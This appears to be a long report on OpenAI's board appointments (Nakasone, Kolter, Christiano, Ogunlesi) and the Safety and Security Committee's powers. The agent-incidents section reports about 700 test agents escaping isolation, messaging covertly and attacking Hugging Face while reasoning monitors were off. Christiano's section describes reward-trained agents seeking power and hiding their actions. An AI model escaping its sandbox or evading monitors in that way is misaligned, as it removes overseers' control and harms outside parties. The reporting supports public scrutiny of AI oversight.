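On 13 June 2024 OpenAI announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, had become the eighth member of its board. He had run the National Security Agency (NSA) until February. OpenAI said he would help protect its systems from hackers. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who exposed the NSA's surveillance programmes in 2013, saw the appointment as a threat to everyone who used ChatGPT.

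### What Nakasone ran

The NSA is the US government's main agency for signals intelligence, which means it intercepts phone calls, emails and other electronic communications. US Cyber Command, part of the military, defends American networks and attacks those of adversaries. One officer heads both, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

Nakasone held the joint post from May 2018 to 2 February 2024, according to Lennon's *OpenAI Appoints Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone to Board of Directors*. Donald Trump chose him and Joe Biden kept him on. Under his command, American units disrupted Iranian and Russian hackers and went abroad to help other countries strengthen their networks. He favoured "persistent engagement", his term for confronting adversaries continually instead of waiting for them to attack.

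He also had some experience with AI security. In September 2023 the NSA announced an Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which was to work closely with American companies.

While he ran the NSA, Nakasone publicly urged Congress to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the government compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States, without a separate warrant for each person. These include messages they exchange with Americans. Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, two months before Nakasone joined OpenAI's board.

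By then he was the founding director of Vanderbilt University's national security institute, a research professor and a special adviser to the chancellor, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors*.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI (2024) said it needed to protect the supercomputers it uses for training, its model weights and its customers' data. It also wanted Nakasone's help in understanding how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks on frequent targets such as hospitals, schools and banks. His first assignment was to join the new Safety and Security Committee.

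Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the result is a set of files that someone can copy. A thief with enough computers could run the model without paying to develop it, and could retrain it to remove safeguards, such as those against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI can suspend a customer who misuses ChatGPT, but it could not monitor a stolen copy or get it back.

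The theft of a model could destroy much of OpenAI's safety work on it, as well as the company's commercial lead. This is a good reason to want a security expert on the board. But protecting a model from theft doesn't make it behave well when OpenAI itself runs it, and nothing in Nakasone's career suggests expertise in that problem.

### Snowden's objection

The day after the announcement, Edward Snowden called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He told people never to trust OpenAI or its products, and said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director*).

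Snowden didn't explain his view in detail, but there is a strong case for it. People tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships, work and politics, so OpenAI holds the kind of information an intelligence agency would want. Snowden's leaks had shown how the NSA obtained data from American technology companies. The government usually demands such data in secret, so users can't find out or object.

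Even when the law compels a company to cooperate, the company can still decide how much data to keep, whether to challenge an order in court and whether to do more than the law requires. A director who ran the NSA for nearly six years and defended its surveillance powers might regard close cooperation as normal, and he could influence those decisions without being part of a plot.

Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* objected to senior officials moving into companies that may seek government business. It argued that OpenAI should not use AI safety concerns to push Nakasone's appointment through.

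The best reply to critics of the appointment is that foreign governments want to steal OpenAI's secrets, so the company needs someone who understands how those governments operate. Nakasone had directed both attacks on foreign networks and the defence of American ones, and very few people have done both at that level. Better security would also protect users, whose conversations hackers could also steal.

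The government can compel OpenAI to provide information that Section 702 covers, no matter who sits on the board. A sympathetic director would matter only where the company had some discretion.

A board seat gave Nakasone a vote and the power to hold management to account, which he would not have had as an adviser. In October 2024 OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey, previously head of information security at the data company Palantir, to run its security (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). A board without any security expertise would struggle to judge whether Stuckey's defences were good enough.

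Snowden and OpenAI also disagreed about secrecy. In 2023 he had criticised the company for refusing to publish its training data and weights, and part of Nakasone's job was to keep the weights secret. Snowden worried mainly about what OpenAI and the government might do with their power, while OpenAI worried about outsiders stealing its technology.

### What evidence could settle the dispute?

The appointment alone doesn't show which of the two reasons OpenAI had for choosing Nakasone. Snowden's case would be much stronger if documents or testimony showed that OpenAI had voluntarily given user data to intelligence agencies, or that Nakasone had pressed it to do so. Evidence that he had made management fix security weaknesses, or had supported a legal challenge to a surveillance order, would favour the other explanation.

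No evidence of either kind is public. We can conclude less from that than we could in most disputes, because companies can't freely disclose national security orders and OpenAI doesn't publish its board's minutes.

The most relevant evidence so far is OpenAI's February 2026 agreement to supply AI for classified work at the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out the terms. The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the deal; they would need a new agreement.

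This result would be strange if OpenAI had appointed Nakasone to bring it closer to the NSA, but the agreement answers only part of Snowden's objection. It covers what the department may do with OpenAI's tools, not when the government can obtain ordinary ChatGPT users' conversations. Its surveillance clauses protect Americans, while Snowden was speaking of everyone on earth and Section 702 is aimed at foreigners. It is also not known whether Nakasone had any part in the negotiations.

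Some people inside OpenAI were unhappy with the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior employee, resigned over it in early March, according to Michigan Public (2026).

### Did Nakasone lead OpenAI into defence work?

OpenAI's move towards the military began before Nakasone joined. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security projects and cited a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

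Nakasone was still running the NSA at the time, so he can't have made this change as an OpenAI director. OpenAI may instead have recruited a general because it had already decided to work with the government.

The new policy allowed much more than cybersecurity. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it wasn't directly developing a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, thought the company had shifted its emphasis from safety to legality.

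OpenAI's defence business grew after Nakasone arrived. By October 2024 OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps companies sell to the government, hoping to win Pentagon work. Later that year it agreed with Anduril, a weapons company, to combine its models with Anduril's data on drone threats.

In June 2025 OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) emphasised cyber defence and administrative uses, such as improving health care for service members and analysing purchasing data. The Pentagon's notice, which HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* reproduces, says the prototypes were for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". This is close to what Suchman had predicted.

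The contract was worth up to $200 million, but the department committed just under $2 million at the start, about 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's record, last updated in March 2026, shows that officials had extended the contract by a year but added only one dollar to the committed sum. Even the full amount would have been small for OpenAI, whose revenue was running at about $10 billion a year in June 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

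OpenAI's competitors won similar contracts without Nakasone, so OpenAI may not have needed him to win its own. In July 2025 the same Pentagon office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, and xAI's was also worth up to $200 million, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported. The Pentagon evidently wanted to buy from all the leading American developers. Nakasone may have helped OpenAI understand its customer or win its award a month earlier, but no public evidence shows that he did.

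On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced its next prominent recruit from the Pentagon, former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who would become senior counselor for national security modernization rather than a board member. Driscoll, who had left the Army two months earlier, is to advise the company and its partners on national security uses of AI, particularly among US allies, and explain to OpenAI's staff what security institutions need.

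Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, called OpenAI's hiring of a former Army Secretary part of a trend of recruiting senior officials to strengthen its government business. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, placed Nakasone's appointment in the same pattern.

Both appointments fit the pattern, but the two men have different jobs. OpenAI hired Driscoll openly to work on military and government uses of AI, while it gave Nakasone a vote on the board and a seat on the committee that oversees security. Nakasone's reputation may still reassure government buyers, and OpenAI may well have wanted that too. But the company can recruit a former official to advise on such work without making him a director, as it did with Driscoll.

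### What has Nakasone said as a director?

Since joining the board, Nakasone has mostly spoken publicly about American security and has said little about what he does at OpenAI. In February 2025 he told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that the United States was falling "increasingly behind" its adversaries in cyberspace. He pointed to Chinese breaches of American telecommunications companies, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind*.

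In the same speech he said AI might make attacks more dangerous, because an AI agent could move through a network, adapt to its layout, evade its defences and choose its own targets. He also raised the prospect of drones using AI to select targets. He later told reporters that the United States needed more offensive cyber operations, though offence wasn't the only thing it needed.

In April 2025 Nakasone interviewed Altman at Vanderbilt's annual security summit, which Nakasone's institute hosted. Altman said he would "never say never" to helping the Pentagon build a weapons platform, but didn't expect to do so in the foreseeable future, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Won’t Rule Out Helping Pentagon on AI Weapons* (2025). The event was public, and Vanderbilt had identified Nakasone as an OpenAI director when it announced Altman's appearance. The arrangement was still awkward, because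 Nakasone was giving a prominent stage to a chief executive he was supposed to oversee.

At another conference in March 2026, he said Americans had "become numb" to cyberattacks. He complained that the government had lost ground in its outreach to private companies, including through the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, set up while he was director (CyberScoop, *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity is slipping*, 2026). He clearly wants companies and intelligence agencies to work together closely. His supporters think such cooperation helps companies learn about threats in time, but people who share Snowden's fears would find it less reassuring.

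Earlier that month Nakasone had criticised the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government responded by labelling it a supply chain risk, which meant it could lose government business. According to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026), Nakasone said the country needed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that the label could damage the trust the Pentagon had built with Silicon Valley.

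Nakasone was defending Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, and criticising the department he had served for much of his career, which makes it harder to see him simply as the government's representative on the board. But OpenAI had already taken the same position on Anthropic, so this doesn't show that he is independent of the company's management.

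## What does Zico Kolter bring, and how much power does his committee have?

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board on 8 August 2024. Within six weeks he was chairing its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can hold back a new model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware relied heavily on that power when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. The committee works in secret, but court testimony and a serious security failure in 2026 give some idea of its power.

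### Kolter's research

Kolter has worked at Carnegie Mellon since 2012 and heads its machine learning department. OpenAI (2024) listed him as chief expert at the German engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. He was previously chief data scientist at C3.ai, a business software company.

Much of his research concerns robustness, meaning whether an AI system keeps working properly when someone tampers with its input. Image classifiers, which label pictures, often mislabel a photograph that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers can test a classifier against known attacks, but one that passes may still fail against an attack nobody has tried.

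Kolter developed the first methods for creating deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. This guarantee is a mathematical proof that changing an input by less than a certain amount cannot alter the label the model gives it.

Suppose a classifier uses only two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. It calculates a score, 2*a* − *b*, and labels the picture a stop sign if the score is above zero. In one picture *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, so the score is 0.7. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, the most damaging change is to lower *a* to 0.5 and raise *b* to 0.6, which still leaves a score of 0.4. The label is therefore safe against every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has thought of. But if the attacker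 can change each pixel by 0.3, the score can fall to −0.2, and the classifier no longer labels the picture a stop sign.

The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or other kinds of change, such as turning the sign sideways. It also doesn't show that the original label was right, since a classifier can mistake a billboard for a stop sign and keep doing so when the image changes slightly. Real networks are much harder to analyse, because they combine millions of calculations in many layers. Finding the exact worst case usually takes too long, so researchers calculate a cautious limit on how far the score could fall.

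Kolter also pioneered the use of optimisation inside neural networks. An ordinary network learns from examples and may follow a rule only approximately. In Kolter's approach, one layer solves an optimisation problem by finding the best answer among those that obey the rule. A network that planned electricity generation, for instance, could match supply to demand every time.

In 2023 his team turned to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and showed that a computer could automatically find ways around the models' safeguards. Before that, people had mostly looked for these workarounds by hand.

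Kolter therefore brought much of the technical knowledge that Mowshowitz had found missing in March 2024. He can read a safety evaluation and judge whether the tests were hard enough. But his research can't give the committee a guarantee for ChatGPT like the one for the two pixels. Even deciding what such a guarantee would cover is difficult, because nobody can list every harmless rewording of a question or define a harmful answer as exactly as a wrong label.

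Kolter knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015, as O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (2025). His job at Gray Swan could create a conflict of interest, because the company works on AI security and OpenAI and its competitors are natural customers. Not For Private Gain (2026) found commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors that September, but did not include Kolter among them.

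### From advisory group to oversight committee

OpenAI formed the SSC on 28 May 2024, when its reputation on safety was suffering. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left the company earlier that month. They had jointly led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Leike had complained publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety.

The original committee was badly placed to supervise management because six of its nine members worked for OpenAI. Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, led it. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days, as the company was starting to train its next leading model.

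Nakasone joined the committee in June and Kolter in August. OpenAI reorganised it on 16 September 2024, about three weeks after the 90 days ran out. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee would become an independent "Board oversight committee" with authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns. Altman and Taylor left, Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed.

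This was an improvement because Altman no longer sat on the body that judged his decisions, and the committee could do more than advise. But "independent" only meant independent of management. All four members were OpenAI directors, and they depended on the company's employees for nearly everything they knew about an unreleased model.

### What the attorneys general required

Kolter told O'Brien that the promises OpenAI made to California and Delaware in October 2025 largely confirmed the powers his committee already had. The main difference is that OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

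Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and oversees how OpenAI and the companies it controls develop and deploy models. OpenAI Group had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can also demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

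That last power matters because OpenAI sets the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to release. If the committee could object only to a model that crossed a threshold, management could avoid most objections by setting the thresholds high.

The agreements also require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation can normally weigh its mission against shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to release an unsafe model because a delay would cost billions would break the company's charter. As Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025, the rule covers every decision SSC members make in that role.

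Outsiders can't tell how far these powers reach, because OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. It also has not published the contract or the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority. It is unclear, for example, whether the committee had any say in the February 2026 agreement with the Defense Department. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing.

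The terms for ordinary directors are weaker. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards receive annual training on their duty of loyalty to the mission rather than to private interests, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This could be one of the most useful terms for Kolter if the Foundation uses it to get staff for his committee.

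### Why does Kolter only observe at the company?

The attorneys general required the SSC's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and barred the chair from OpenAI Group's. The Delaware Department of Justice said it wanted to keep the company's financial interests from diluting the public safety mission, which probably explains the rule. A director of both boards might review a sales forecast that depends on a new model and then have to decide whether that model is safe. The rules forbid the director to consider shareholders' interests in the safety decision, but the director would still know what a delay would cost the company.

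Kolter can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors, including any additional material they get on safety. He will therefore often know how a delay would affect the company's commercial plans. Unlike the directors, he has no duty to shareholders and no part in setting those plans.

In return, Kolter has no vote at the company, even on whether to dismiss Altman. The rule exempts only the committee's chair from duties to shareholders. When OpenAI completed the recapitalization, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on both boards, so three of the committee's four members had those duties.

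### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

When OpenAI restructured, there was no public evidence that the committee had ever used its power. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" for this reason, saying there was no sign that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

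In his interview with O'Brien, published that November, Kolter said the committee could ask for a delay until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

On 12 May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" on two occasions, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by requesting more information before a final review, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

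His testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what management has already decided. The committee's questions may matter more than its two formal requests, because employees who expect to be questioned have a reason to do more testing beforehand. The testimony is also evidence against part of Weissman's criticism, though Weissman made it before any of this was public.

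The committee has had releases delayed twice, but it is not known to have ordered any cancelled, which would be a much stronger use of its power. Kolter's published testimony doesn't identify the models or give the length of the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would seriously hurt the business.

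### The agent incidents of 2026

The committee's oversight faced a more severe test in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of unreleased models by running them as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. It was supposed to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other, but about 700 of them broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, over roughly two and a half days.

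OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents began exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board on 12 May, the same day Kolter testified. On 27 June OpenAI's security responders traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct were not running on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged missing or failing to act on several warnings.

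It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings. Its only confirmed role was to oversee OpenAI's review of the incident afterwards, as a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026). That was a sensible job for the committee if it hadn't known about the earlier problems, but if it had, the review it oversaw should have covered its own conduct.

The attack also showed a weakness in relying on control over releases, because the models did their damage during testing, before the committee would have had to decide whether the public could use them. The committee has authority over development too, so it could have set rules for testing or demanded that OpenAI stop. But to do that it needed to know what was happening in the company's research systems, and OpenAI itself took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack.

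Four or five part-time directors can't follow such work closely without staff. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire people. Ten months later Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor had testified in May that OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation, but the agreements give the Foundation a much larger role in safety than that.

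Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that, after the attack, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

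These pauses show that OpenAI will accept expensive delays in some circumstances, but we can't learn much from them about Kolter's committee, because the company announced the August measures as its own decisions. The committee may have insisted on them, approved them or only been told about them.

Astra's release is more informative. By early September OpenAI had designated the model as having critical hacking abilities but had not yet updated the Preparedness Framework to specify safeguards for that level. It released Astra around the same time. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), an account of a TechCrunch report, states that the SSC has the final say on such releases. The committee must therefore have allowed this one, or at least chosen not to stop it. It may have had good reasons, since OpenAI had announced extra monitoring and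 security, but the committee has not published its reasoning. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents when the article appeared.

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. California wants financial penalties and court orders to change the company's conduct.

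OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed or faced reports of similar break-ins. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI would have disclosed only a third of its incidents, if the state's figures are right.

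The attorney general is now suing the Foundation as well as the company, though a year earlier he had accepted the restructuring partly because the Foundation would oversee safety. If the case goes ahead, the two sides may have to exchange documents that show which incidents the committee knew about and when.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He is one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that OpenAI and other companies use to train chatbots to give the kinds of answers people prefer.

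He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government under two administrations. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he evaluated leading AI models at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and worked on ways to reduce their risks.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% chance that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI within a year, and a 15% chance within three years. He stressed that these numbers were his personal judgement, not the output of a precise model. He wrote that if alignment does not improve and companies build AI far more capable than people, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

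One of the two parts of Christiano's argument concerns speed. AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, and each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers to make further improvements. He thinks this could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. He thinks full automation could be anywhere from several months to several years away.

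The other part concerns training. Developers reward agents for succeeding at tasks, which could lead agents to seek power, evade human control and hide their actions if doing so brings more reward. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano thinks recent incidents suggest it is already more than theoretical.

The break-ins of 2026 are direct evidence that agents can evade their developers' controls. The forecast of runaway progress is less well supported. It depends on whether automated research can overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and Christiano himself calls the evidence very uncertain.

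Christiano's expertise complements Kolter's. Kolter is best known for studying how systems behave when outsiders attack them, while Christiano has spent much of his career on the possibility that a system will itself pursue the wrong goals. The committee needed both kinds of knowledge by July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents carried out the attacks. Christiano is also the committed advocate on existential risk whom Mowshowitz had wanted on the board two and a half years earlier.

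Christiano said he did not think OpenAI, or the industry in general, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He also said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The SSC does poorly by that standard, because outsiders can verify almost nothing about its decisions.

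Christiano's government post creates a possible conflict of interest. The Foundation described him as a senior adviser at CAISI, which evaluates leading AI models, and said he would recuse himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals, which restrict only his government work, should prevent him from officially judging a company he helps govern, but they also deprive CAISI of an expert on one of its main tasks. The Foundation did not explain how he would handle any confidential information he had learned about competitors' models.

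Accounts differ on which boards Kolter joined. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he would be a director of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be one of its directors and a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. The Foundation's account is more reliable because the Foundation makes both appointments.

The difference determines whether OpenAI kept its promise to appoint a second director who serves only the Foundation. The deadline was late October 2026, and the two bankers who had joined in July sat on both boards, so neither counted. Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's requirement for at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. California's version is less clear because it refers to "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. This could be read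 strictly to mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano. It more naturally means anyone on the nonprofit's board at the deadline, and on that reading OpenAI met the requirement about seven weeks early.

Christiano's arrival reduces the overlap between the boards only slightly. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also govern the company. His vote matters more on the SSC. Unless its other members have changed, he and Kolter hold two of its five seats and need only D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman to join them to win a vote to delay a model.

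## Why did OpenAI appoint Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor?

On 14 January 2025 OpenAI announced its tenth director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP). A week later OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. Ogunlesi understood how to finance construction on that scale, but his firm was also investing heavily in data centres.

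### From law to infrastructure

Ogunlesi was 71 when he joined the board. He studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, then law and business at Harvard. Like Seligman, he clerked for Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. After working at the New York law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, he spent 23 years at the bank Credit Suisse. From 2002 to 2004 he ran its investment banking division, which helped companies raise money and buy other businesses.

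He was also a director of the investment bank Goldman Sachs from 2012 to 2024, according to BlackRock's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), and served as the bank's lead director. When a company's chief executive also chairs the board, a lead director heads the outside directors and usually plays a large part in evaluating the chief executive. This experience could help OpenAI's board, whose own attempt to dismiss a chief executive had gone badly.

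Ogunlesi and his partners founded GIP in 2006. The firm collects money from large investors, buys infrastructure, tries to run it better and later sells it. By January 2024 it managed more than $100 billion, and the 40 or so companies it had invested in employed about 115,000 people. BlackRock listed Gatwick, Edinburgh and Sydney airports among GIP's investments, along with the Port of Melbourne, the data centre company CyrusOne and the renewable energy company Clearway.

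BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, agreed that month to buy GIP for $3 billion in cash and about 12 million of its own shares. This was probably the highest price ever paid for a private equity firm, according to Axios' *BlackRock gets even bigger, striking $12.5 billion deal for Global Infrastructure Partners* (2024). The sale closed on 1 October 2024. BlackRock combined GIP with its own infrastructure business, which brought the total under management to about $170 billion, and left Ogunlesi in charge (BlackRock, 2024). He soon joined BlackRock's board.

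### What OpenAI wanted from him

OpenAI said that Ogunlesi would bring expertise in corporate finance, infrastructure investment and global market strategy. Taylor praised his record of leading global organisations through complex business conditions. Ogunlesi said that careful investment in infrastructure would be "key to unlocking AI's full potential".

Stargate showed why OpenAI cared about infrastructure. Its first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese technology group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. They planned to begin spending $100 billion immediately and to spend up to $500 billion over four years. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Elon Musk wrote that the partners didn't have the money, but Altman denied this.

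OpenAI and its partners would have to raise most of the money for Stargate from outside investors and lenders. The project's full cost was about 50 times OpenAI's annual revenue in mid-2025, and nearly three times the total assets that Ogunlesi's enlarged business managed.

OpenAI was also trying to change its legal structure when it appointed Ogunlesi. In December 2024 it had proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would be easier to sell to investors than the capped claims on profit it had offered until then. NBC Miami presented the appointment as the latest step in the push towards a for-profit structure.

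OpenAI may have wanted Ogunlesi, a former head of investment banking, to help the board with a large share issue, but it could have found many bankers with that experience. His knowledge of infrastructure was much rarer, and OpenAI emphasised it in the announcement. The board probably knew about Stargate when it chose him, because the partners must have been negotiating the plan before they launched it. The needs for financial and infrastructure expertise were closely connected in any case, because OpenAI wanted a conventional share structure largely so that it could raise money for computing power.

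McKay suggested that Ogunlesi's connections could help OpenAI secure resources and partnerships. That would make him useful to management, but a director's main job is to question management's plans. A director who has helped arrange a deal is badly placed to tell colleagues it is too expensive.

### How a data centre is financed

A developer first needs land, permits and a large supply of electricity, then looks for a tenant willing to sign a long lease, often for 10 or 15 years. Lenders cover much of the construction cost based on that lease, and investors provide the rest. The parties usually set up a separate company for each project, so the lenders have a claim on the building and its rent but not on the investors' other property.

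Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Investors contribute $2 billion and borrow $8 billion at 7% interest, which costs $560 million a year. If the rent brings in $1 billion after running costs, the investors have $440 million left before they repay any of the loan. That is a 22% return on their $2 billion.

Borrowing raises the return but makes the project fragile. If the tenant can pay only half the rent, the income of $500 million no longer covers the interest, and the lenders may take the building. If the grid connection comes a year late, the investors owe $560 million in interest before they receive any rent.

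Lenders therefore care a great deal about whether the tenant can pay for the whole lease. OpenAI was growing quickly but losing money, so lenders put more value on a promise to pay from a financially stronger company. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the data centre with money from the investment firm Blue Owl and others. Oracle leased it and sells computing power to OpenAI, so the owners rely on Oracle for their rent and Oracle relies on OpenAI's payments.

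Software executives rarely face these problems, because their companies usually rent computers from a cloud provider and can rent fewer if demand falls. An infrastructure investor has spent years deciding who should pay if a building is late, a power supply fails or a customer leaves. Ogunlesi could tell OpenAI's board which terms a landlord or lender would accept and which of management's assumptions about construction were too optimistic.

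His experience may be less useful for predicting demand. When he sold GIP, Ogunlesi said investors valued infrastructure partly for its stable cash flows. People will probably still need airports and ports in 20 years, but nobody can forecast demand for computing power as confidently. The chips inside a data centre, which often cost more than the building, may also be out of date within a few years.

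These commitments could also affect safety. A company that owes large fixed payments needs revenue to meet them, so delaying a profitable model becomes more expensive. OpenAI Group's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide safety questions, but they also decide how much the company commits to spend. Ogunlesi may be the director best able to recognise when long-term contracts would leave OpenAI unable to afford a pause. No public evidence shows whether he has raised the issue.

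### His firm's interest in data centres

GIP was already investing in the data centres and power that OpenAI needed. In 2022 GIP and another investment firm, KKR, bought the data centre operator CyrusOne for about $15 billion. In autumn 2024 GIP and BlackRock launched a $30 billion fund for data centres and their power supply. McKay credited Ogunlesi with leading the effort. The fund's backers included Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and MGX, which invested in Stargate a few months later. In March 2025 OpenAI's competitor xAI joined the partnership behind the fund. That October the partnership joined GIP and MGX in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion.

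A company that GIP owns could therefore become OpenAI's landlord or sell it electricity. Ogunlesi has duties to both OpenAI and GIP, which would have opposing interests in the price. OpenAI's board papers may also contain forecasts of how much computing power it will need and where, which would be valuable to any data centre investor, even one without a contract with OpenAI.

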